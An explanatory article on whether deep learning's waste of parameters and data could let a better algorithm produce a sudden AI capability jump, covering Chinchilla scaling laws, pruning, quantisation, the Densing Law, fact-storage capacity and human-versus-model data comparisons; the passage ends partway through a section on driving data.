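# Parameter and sample-efficiency overhangs in deep learning and the risk of sudden AI capability jumps

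## What is an overhang, and how could it lead to a sudden jump?

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is a resource that builds up because something needed to use it is missing. The resource is usually computing hardware, and what is missing is usually a better algorithm. Once someone supplies the missing part, all of the built-up resource becomes usable at about the same time, so AI systems might make a jump, which is an advance in weeks or months that would have taken years at the earlier rate of progress.

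The idea is relevant to deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and AI agents, because deep learning uses so much data and computing power. Developers train their largest models on trillions of words, using buildings full of specialised chips, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as many words. Perhaps current methods are wasteful, and a much better one would run on chips that companies already own. Some researchers fear that such a discovery would leave no time to test or regulate the resulting systems. Others attribute the apparent waste to causes that no algorithm will remove, or expect the improvements to come gradually. The dispute is about quantities, and stating it requires a few terms and one formula.

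### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A large language model is a program that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which tokens come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, an algorithm gives the model a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. After a very large number of these corrections, developers freeze the parameters and deploy the model.

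Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over many positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in seven. A loss of zero would require the model to predict every token correctly with complete certainty, which is impossible for real text.

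Compute is the amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so total training compute C is about 6ND. Two of the six operations are for computing the prediction, and four are for computing how to correct the parameters. Running the trained model takes only the first two, or about 2N operations per token, however much data it was trained on. Developers who expect many users therefore often train a small model for longer than they would if only training compute mattered, because the extra training happens once and the smaller model saves compute on every token it later processes.

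### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. The best-known one comes from the laboratory DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted one equation to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

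E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can guess every next word. It should equal the entropy of the text, which measures this unpredictability. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, because even a perfectly trained transformer, the standard type of network for language, falls short of a perfect predictor if it is small. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training on a limited sample of text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from their experiments.

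The first published constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper, refitted the curve and got noticeably different numbers. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as the DeepMind researchers confirmed, and rounding in the published values made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

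L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Because the exponents are small, returns diminish steeply. Halving the parameter penalty takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 6.7 times as much data. The small exponents also make a better training method very valuable. A method that halved B and left the other constants unchanged would lower the loss by as much as a 6.7-fold increase in data. Such a method is consistent with the formula, whose constants describe transformers trained in the usual way on a particular kind of text. A different learning algorithm would have its own constants, and perhaps a different formula.

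The formula also gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Substituting C/6N for D and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero shows that the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, meaning that the two penalties are equal once each is multiplied by its exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters then changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Because α and β are nearly equal, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the ratio by only about 16 percent with the corrected constants. Besiroglu and colleagues put the ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter. The flawed constants had implied about 70, which contradicted the DeepMind team's other two estimation methods.

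The formula is more reliable for describing existing training runs than for forecasting new ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fitted it to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula is adequate for a worked example at the scale of 2022, but it can't reliably predict what a model with a thousand times more compute would achieve.

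### Efficient in what?

A language model can be inefficient in at least three ways. Parameter efficiency is how much ability a model has for its number of parameters. Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of data. Compute efficiency is how much ability a training method yields for a given amount of compute. A change of method can improve one of these and worsen another, even when the model reaches the same loss.

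DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives such a model a loss of 2.00. A model a quarter of the size can match it if it trains for longer:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | about 630 billion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
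| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The small model needs a quarter of the parameters and about half the compute of the large one, but twice the data. It is therefore more parameter-efficient and compute-efficient, but less sample-efficient. A developer short of chips would choose the small model, while one who had run out of text would choose the large one.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested a version of this comparison by using Gopher's compute budget to train a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, only 0.03 below Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it averaged 67.5 percent, more than seven points higher. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a visible change in ability, and the formula doesn't show how to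 predict one from the other.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency over a reference method, so it puts better methods and more chips on a single scale. The small model in the table matches the large one using 2.6 × 10^23 operations instead of 5.0 × 10^23, a gain of 1.9, so a developer who switched methods would have 1.9 times as much effective compute on the same machines. The number of years of progress in a jump depends on how fast effective compute was growing before it. A sudden hundredfold gain would bring two years of progress at once if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, and a little over four years if it had been growing threefold a year.

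### Where the overhang terms come from

The term "hardware overhang" predates the success of deep learning. Anders Sandberg used it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarises a talk he gave with Carl Shulman on what holds back human-level AI. They reasoned that if hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving while researchers search for the missing insight, and by the time they find it there will be enough computing power to run many copies, or a much faster or larger version, straight away. Sandberg leaned towards software as the bottleneck, because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without comparable growth in machine intelligence. He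 concluded that human-level AI would arrive either early and fairly gently or late and sharply, and that a late but smooth arrival was hard to argue for.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) called the same situation a "computing overhang". The philosopher Nick Bostrom then put the idea in its standard context in a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In his account, there is a hardware overhang if enough computing power already exists to run vast numbers of copies at great speed when someone creates human-level software. He also named two other kinds of overhang. A "content overhang" is ready-made material, such as the internet, that a new system could absorb once it could read well enough. An "algorithm overhang" is a set of improvements that people have already designed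 and the system could adopt, which he thought possible but less likely.

The content overhang no longer fits how AI is developed. Bostrom pictured a system that reached human level before reading the existing body of written material, but developers now train models on much of the internet from the start. A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, whose discussion appears in *Superintelligence 6*, raised this problem early, asking why a system that could read at great speed would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level.

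*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, turns Bostrom's remark into a definition. A hardware overhang occurs when enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does. The entry also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap. The first powerful AI would then be very expensive, and for a while there would be few copies of it.

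The current sense of "algorithmic overhang" comes from the blogger lsusr. In *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, lsusr argued that today's neural networks learn so little from each example that no amount of scaling will make them beat the human brain in every domain. According to lsusr, the brain runs a radically different learning algorithm that would fit into a handful of papers, and once those papers are public, computers will run it at scale within ten years. Asked how sure this was, lsusr answered "at least 10%", which is low for a post with such an unqualified title but high enough to take seriously given the stakes.

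Readers of the post objected to the name because others already used "hardware overhang" for this situation, in which the hardware is good enough but the algorithms are not, and the post's title seemed to describe the reverse. lsusr accepted "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" instead, an accurate term that hardly anyone uses.

People still use "compute overhang" in different senses, so two people can agree that there is a large one while meaning entirely different things. The *Computing Overhang* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Some researchers mean that a developer could quickly enlarge its biggest training run. Others mean only that the world already has enough chips for human-level AI, which is nearly empty as a claim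 because the number of chips needed depends entirely on how good the method is. In the debate over pausing AI, the word often refers to chips that would accumulate while training was on hold.

From here on, "hardware overhang" means that far more hardware exists than the first system with a given ability needs, and "algorithmic overhang" means that a large efficiency gain is feasible on existing hardware but nobody has found it. Finding the gain can create a hardware overhang. If a new method needs a hundredth of the compute, the world suddenly has a hundred times more hardware than the task requires. This doesn't always happen, because a method that learned from much less data but needed more arithmetic per token might solve a shortage of text without freeing any chips.

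Elicitation overhang refers to abilities that a model already has but nobody has drawn out. The software around the model can account for part of this overhang. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It writes the model's prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back in. A better harness can suddenly raise performance without changing the model's parameters. Such gains might also come as a surprise. But they would show that people had underestimated an existing model, whereas an algorithmic overhang concerns models that nobody has yet trained.

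### The argument for a sudden jump

People who worry about an algorithmic overhang rarely write their case out in full. It has four premises:

1. Today's models are far from efficient.
2. A much better method exists, and it would work on existing hardware.
3. The better method will arrive in one large step, without many small ones before it.
4. Existing hardware will amplify the gain at once.

If all four hold, capability jumps. Each can fail in its own way.

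Much of the support for the claim of inefficiency comes from a comparison with the brain. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison would be misleading if models needed their size and data because of how much they have to know. A model that can answer questions about tax law, Finnish grammar and protein chemistry must store those facts somewhere, and no method can compress them below their information content. The claim of inefficiency would be false if shrinking models, or training them on much less data, soon caused losses of ability that no change of method could repair. It could also be true of one resource but not another, since models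 might waste data but use their parameters fairly well.

The waste in current methods does not prove that a more efficient method exists. lsusr and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both take the brain as proof, since it learns well from little data. But the brain's performance might depend on something that programmers cannot reproduce on chips. Evolution could have built in much of what a newborn would otherwise have to learn. The brain's physical structure could matter too. One reader of lsusr's post noted that a neuron has between a thousand and a hundred thousand connections, and guessed that a transistor has around ten. If either explanation is right, the brain's method may be of no use in a data centre. Even if the method would work on chips, it might take fifty years to find, in which case the premise would be true but of little use for planning.

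The idea that AI could advance in a single large step goes back at least to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He imagines that programmers lack one key insight for a long time while everything else is put in place. When they find it, the AI might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. *Superintelligence 6* grants that this is conceivable but objects that such steps seem rare at large scale in any technology, and that nothing about intelligence makes them more likely in AI than in other projects.

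An overhang leads to a sudden jump only if someone finds a version of the new method that works extremely well before anyone finds one that works moderately well. Otherwise developers adopt the moderate version, gain a factor of two or three, and improve it from there. A hundredfold gain is about seven doublings, and if they come a few months apart, the total is just as large but there is no sudden jump. Progress could still be alarmingly fast, though people would see it coming. lsusr's own timetable is compatible with this slower progress. It allows up to ten years from publication to running the algorithm at scale, and up to ten more before a start-up could afford to run it beyond the level of the smartest human.

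The remaining question is whether enough hardware would be available. Sandberg's version of the argument supposed that when the insight came, there would already be more computing power than anyone needed for AI. The reading group in *Superintelligence 6* found this odd, because if hardware is cheap and helps, developers will already be using a lot of it. They are, but if the gain comes from efficiency, the hardware doesn't have to be idle, because its owners can switch it from the old method to the new one. Training also ties up far more hardware than a single copy of the finished model needs. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N per token, so the compute that trained the model could run it on about three times as many tokens as its training data contained. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*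 makes a similar point, that the end of a training run frees hardware for large numbers of fast copies.

Amplification would still be slow or weak if the new method suited a different kind of chip, or if its advantage shrank as models grew. The latter is a serious risk for any discovery tested only on small models. Developers would also have to train new models from scratch, which takes months at the largest scale. Some steps between more effective compute and more ability, such as laboratory experiments, take time that a better algorithm would not shorten.

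## How many parameters does an ability need?

If language models waste parameters, engineers should be able to remove some without making the models much worse. They have been trying for years, mostly because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Neural Net Sparsity*, a bibliography of this work on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes neural networks as having orders of magnitude more parameters than their tasks need. That is less clearly true of today's large language models. Developers keep fitting reasoning and coding skills into smaller models, but a model of a given size answers about as many obscure factual questions in 2026 as one did in 2023.

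### Shrinking a trained network

Pruning deletes parameters from a trained network. The simplest method finds the parameters closest to zero, which usually affect the output least, and sets them to zero. These zeros are scattered throughout the network, so ordinary chips run it hardly any faster. Structured pruning instead removes whole components, such as neurons or layers, which leaves a smaller network that any chip can run faster.

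Language models tolerate only a little pruning before they get noticeably worse. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) tested mathematics and programming versions of Alibaba's Qwen models pruned by 5 to 35 percent. Performance declined gently at first and more steeply beyond 15 to 20 percent, where the models also began to have trouble ending their answers. Zhang and Lange's *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) found a similar sharp drop in models that operate household devices, even after further training to repair the damage. The drop came early in dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, tolerated much more pruning. Pruned models started to get the specifics of a request wrong while they could still recognise what kind of action the user wanted.

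Pruning is especially harmful to long chains of reasoning. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, report that existing structured pruning methods can make performance collapse on AIME, a mathematics competition. Their method keeps all the layers and the attention mechanism, which carries information between tokens, and trims only the blocks that process each token separately. It preserves reasoning much better but saves only 19.7 percent of peak memory on a 14-billion-parameter model. Retraining doesn't fully repair the damage from removing layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes pruned models that still had deficits in reasoning and arithmetic after nearly 100 billion tokens of further training.

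Deleting scattered parameters works better. According to *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), models pruned this way match the originals on most reasoning tests and sometimes beat them. So the models have spare parameters, but these aren't grouped in parts that an engineer can remove.

Quantisation keeps all the parameters but stores each one less precisely. Developers conventionally use 16 bits per parameter, and *QTALE* (2026) cites several studies in which 4 bits were enough to avoid a significant loss of accuracy. Using 4 bits cuts the model's memory to about a quarter but doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), 4-bit models had the best accuracy on reworded or otherwise disturbed prompts for a given total number of bits, and below 4 bits no number of extra parameters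 made up for the change in behaviour. Those models were trained at high precision and rounded afterwards. For models trained with coarse parameters from the start, however, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) reports that it was better to spread a fixed memory budget over more parameters with fewer bits each.

There may be a limit to how far quantisation can compress a model. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the limit is 1.58 bits per weight, which is the information in a choice among three values, such as −1, 0 and 1. If so, quantisation can shrink the memory a 16-bit model needs by about tenfold at most.

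Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, but a teacher can supply its probability for every possible next token, so the student also learns which alternatives were nearly as likely. In a looser form, the student trains on text generated by the teacher.

### Why developers don't start with the small network

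Training a large network first can be worthwhile even when a small one is enough, because, as *Neural Net Sparsity* notes, these small networks typically fail to reach the same quality when developers train them from scratch. One explanation is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. They trained a network, pruned it, and reset the remaining parameters to their original random starting values. When they trained the pruned network again, it learned well from those values but not from new random ones. They concluded that a large network contains many small ones, a few of which happen to start from values that suit the task, and that training finds and develops one of these few.

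The number of tickets grows much faster than the size of the network. A network with 1,000 connections contains about 10^140 different sub-networks of 100 connections, and a network with 2,000 connections contains about 10^171.

Large networks are also easier to optimise. Training can get stuck at a point where every small change to the parameters increases the error. With more parameters, there are more possible changes, so it is more likely that one of them reduces the error. For some simple kinds of network, mathematicians have proved that enough extra parameters guarantee a perfect fit to the training data. A classic example of extra parameters helping training is the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two hidden neurons can represent it, but in practice a network needs around twenty to learn it reliably.

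Spare parameters may therefore be necessary for finding a solution, though not for storing it. If so, compressing a finished model saves compute only when people run it, because the large version has already been trained. An algorithm that went straight to the small solution would save training compute too. Since 2019, several groups have made some progress towards this by training sparse networks from scratch, removing connections that do little and adding others elsewhere during training. A lucky start is then less important, because the arrangement of connections can still change.

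This may not apply fully to large language models. Internet text always contains another pattern or fact that would lower the loss a little, so a well-trained model has a use for every parameter. If reasoning needed only 5 percent of them, training would fill the other 95 percent with less valuable material, which pruning would then remove. The sharp drops in performance after only a little pruning fit this account better than the idea that most of a language model's parameters are needed only during training. Still, pruning can't establish the minimum number of parameters a skill needs, because a skill that could fit in a few may be spread across all of them, so that deleting any part does harm.

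### The Densing Law

Another approach is to compare models from different developers to see how small a good one can be. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective parameter count divided by its actual count. The effective count is how many parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

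To calculate it, the researchers trained small reference models in six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the answers to test questions. These models were too weak to score above chance, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve, from loss to test score. They could then convert any score into a number of parameters by reading both curves backwards, assuming the reference model trains on one trillion tokens.

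They applied this to 29 open models, starting with Meta's Llama 1 from February 2023. All were base models, meaning models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. The five benchmarks were MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, plus BBH for logical reasoning, MATH for competition mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Google's Gemma 2 9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3 4B had reached about 3. The highest density at each date followed

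ln(ρ_max) = At + B

where ρ_max is the highest density so far, t is time in days and A is about 0.007. That means a doubling roughly every 3.3 months. In a later analysis of 51 models up to April 2025, which Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* summarises, the doubling time was 3.5 months.

For a 70-billion-parameter model that is as dense as any of its time, the law implies that these sizes would later match it:

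| Time elapsed | Doubling every 3.3 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| 2 years | 0.45 billion | 0.60 billion |
| 3 years | 36 million | 56 million |

The one-year figure is plausible, but the three-year figure is not. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. That is a tenfold reduction in about three years, while the law implies more than a thousandfold. The true reduction could be larger, since some models with fewer than 7 billion parameters may also match the 2023 model. But Li also observes that models with 135 million and 270 million parameters score near chance on such tests, so 36 million parameters look like far too few.

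Newer small models are nonetheless much better than older ones of the same size. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Google's Gemma 4 26B scores 31 and takes up 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. GLM-4.5-Air, an older Chinese model from 2025, scores 23 with about four times as many parameters, which take up 57 gigabytes at the same precision.

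Over 24 months, the best score of any model running on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47. Hugging Face describe this as a doubling every 10.7 months, but that rate can't be compared with the Densing Law's, because doubling the score isn't equivalent to doubling the parameters. The law predicts that, after those 24 months, the laptop could run a model equivalent to a 2024 model about 150 times as large as the one it ran then. For a 30-billion-parameter model, that means 4.5 trillion parameters, far more than any open model had in 2024, so there is no open model from that year to test the prediction against.

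Much of the gain in density comes from longer training. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain largely to more and better data, noting that Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, when about 20 would have made the best use of its training compute. A developer can raise density this way without any new algorithm. *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (Benjamin and Lawrence, 2026) raises the same objection to the Densing Law, and also criticizes it for relying on such small reference models.

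Contamination is another problem because it can make a small model look nearly as able as a large one. If test questions or close variants get into the training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers, and even small models have plenty of room for them. MMLU has about 14,000 questions with four options each, so its entire answer key comes to 3.5 kilobytes. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models partly because of contamination, but they concede that many developers mix similar material into the main training data, and that some synthetic data inflates scores.

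Many small models also depend on larger ones. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by pruning and distilling an 8-billion-parameter model, and Google distilled Gemma 2 9B from a 27-billion-parameter one. A model's mistakes can sometimes suggest that it learned from other models. Independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. But when Li compared Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 with each of several other companies' models, the two gave the same wrong answer in 36 to 50 percent of the cases where both were wrong. Li takes this as a sign that Baidu trained ERNIE heavily on the output of several other models.

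Compression alone rarely raises density. Xiao and colleagues compared pruned or distilled models with their originals and found that only Gemma 2 9B was denser. They suspect the others needed more training after compression.

If small models have to learn from large ones, they reduce the compute that existing abilities need but don't reach new abilities first. This could still matter for safety. *Neural Net Sparsity* treats compression as a source of AI risk because once any network can do something, a far more efficient one will probably follow, and the same chips could then run many more copies.

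### Testing models on obscure facts

Li suspected that the Densing Law held for skills but not for facts. To test this, he put together 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of a museum or university, or for the research field of a little-known computer scientist. He left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning.

Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone accounted for 91 percent of the variation. He then took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

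accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and β₂ is the monthly improvement for models of the same size. Without the time term, β₁ was 0.149, so twice as many parameters were worth about 0.045. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should gain that much every 3.5 months, or 0.0129 a month. The measured value was 0.0013, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. In a year, the law would have added about 15 percentage points, and the actual trend added less than two.

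Li ran a similar calculation on scores that developers had published for other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Monthly gain at fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in dozens of subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's test | Obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
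| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Models of a given size have improved faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. Ten models is a small sample for a trend, but the SimpleQA results are consistent with those from Li's larger sample.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in the first version of Li's paper and found serious faults. About 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, though there are other Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. The scoring code also contradicted the paper's description of it, which inflated the scores of small models. Correcting both faults lowered Li's estimate of the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. The test is evidently a poor way to estimate the size of closed models.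 But the flat time trend held up in every check they tried, and it remains in the current version of the paper, which uses simpler scoring and drops 89 faulty questions.

Benjamin and Lawrence also object to Li's claim to have "falsified" the Densing Law, which does not concern recall of obscure facts. A flat trend doesn't prove that facts can't be stored in fewer parameters, because developers have focused on reasoning and programming and may not have tried to store more trivia. Newer models also decline to answer more often, and this test counts a refusal as a mistake. Li thinks this is why the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5 percent in version 4.6 to 61.9 percent in version 4.8. To find out whether there is a real limit, researchers have to fill a model with information until no more will fit.

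### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with invented biographies. Each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, nearly all chosen at random. Random data contains no pattern for a model to exploit, and the researchers could calculate exactly how much information there was, about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million biographies, calculated the minimum information each model must hold to reach its accuracy, and divided that by its number of parameters.

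The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or used roughly 24 parameters per person. This capacity hardly varied with the shape of the network or the type of transformer. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach it, and with 100 exposures they stored only 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

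Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the trained model to compress the data. As the dataset grew, memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits rather than 16 raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused.

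The exact number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only about 0.8 when the data are random labels. These experiments agree more on capacity being proportional to model size than on the exact number.

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues published a result that seemed to break this rule. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, they looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The network's width needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A model with 4,617 parameters could learn 49,920 facts, or about eleven facts per parameter.

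That count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token. In this experiment, every person or thing in the facts had its own token, so the table grew with the dataset and reached about 316,000 parameters, or 99 percent of the total. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. Better training had moved the information into the table without compressing it.

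Suppose a model has to store a billion facts of 30 bits each. A 30-bit fact is like a choice among about a billion equally likely possibilities. The total is 30 billion bits, which takes 15 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 8.3 billion at 3.6. If the training data mentions each fact only about 100 times, the model needs 30 billion parameters.

A better algorithm could make fact storage at 8-bit precision at most four times as compact. A parameter stored in 8 bits can't hold more than 8 bits of information, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models keep their full 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after quantisation to 8 bits. Quantising the same models to 4 bits cut their capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. This is hard to reconcile with the reports that 4-bit models lose almost nothing, unless ordinary benchmarks rarely test facts that a model has only just stored.

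### Skills, facts and looking things up

A model can compress skills into fewer parameters because it can learn a short rule, such as one of arithmetic or grammar, instead of storing the many cases the rule covers. Researchers have trained models with fewer than ten million parameters to write simple stories in correct English. Nobody knows the minimum for more advanced reasoning, and the steady gains on GPQA suggest that developers haven't reached it. Models can't compress a fact like a founding date this way because it doesn't follow from a rule. Li found that letting models reason before answering raised their scores by 2.3 points on average but didn't help on the most obscure questions.

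Skill and knowledge can't be fully separated. Programming relies on knowing the names of thousands of library functions, and a doctor's judgement relies on knowing a large number of particular cases. A model that reasons very well but knows few facts would be weak at both. The right size for a model therefore depends on how much detailed knowledge its work requires.

Storing facts takes a lot of memory but not much arithmetic. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models that used only 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token, and their storage capacity was lower than that of dense models of the same total size by a factor of just 1.3. A model could therefore store a large number of facts and use only a small part of that store at each step, which makes the limit on storage a weaker obstacle to gains in compute efficiency than it first appears.

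The facts can also stay outside the model. A model with a search engine or a database doesn't have to remember when a museum opened, and Li cites earlier research in which looking up little-known facts worked when models failed to recall them. For separate facts that somebody has written down, the number of parameters then no longer limits how many a model can use. But lookup takes compute. Reading a 1,000-token page with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^13 operations, as many as a dense 70-billion-parameter model needs to produce 100 tokens.

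Search helps a model less when it doesn't know what to look for. An engineer who has never heard of a particular kind of metal fatigue won't search for it while checking a design, and neither will a model without that knowledge. The model needs at least an outline of each subject in its parameters to choose good searches and notice when a result is wrong. A small model with a search tool can replace a large one on questions that already contain the right search terms, but it is more likely to fail when the task depends on a connection nobody has asked about.

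## How much more data do models need than people?

Current methods might also waste data, and the case for this looks stronger than for wasted parameters. Open language models train on roughly a hundred thousand times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. The gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for what people already know when they start a task, and for a few abilities it nearly disappears. For most practical skills, models still seem to need tens to thousands of times more data than people.

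### Counting the words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". A millionfold difference would require training on 200 trillion tokens. The leading closed developers rarely publish their token counts, but five technical reports on open models include them: *Motif 3* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

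| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 62,500 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 77,500 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 85,000 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 17 trillion | 85,000 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 22 trillion | 110,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 165,000 |

These ratios are 6 to 16 times smaller than Patel's. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, but the error from this is small. Some of Motif 3's tokens span several words, so other models' tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. A bigger question is whether to count synthetic tokens, which are written by a model. About 10 trillion of the tokens that the K2-Horizon team prepared are synthetic, and many of them rework existing text. We don't count a person's own rephrasing of a textbook as extra reading, so there is a case for leaving such tokens out.

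The human figure is less certain than the model figures. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. Patel's rate gives nearly 12 million a year for someone awake 16 hours a day. At the BabyLM rates, a person would hear 36 to 126 million words in 18 years, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's multiple would rise to between 260,000 and 920,000. Those rates leave out reading, which adds a lot for some teenagers. So a multiple of a hundred thousand is a fair round number for open models, and a million is possible when the comparison is with a person who hears little speech and seldom reads.

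### Driving and robots

Patel makes similar comparisons for physical skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel reckons that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data than the teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier life count as training.

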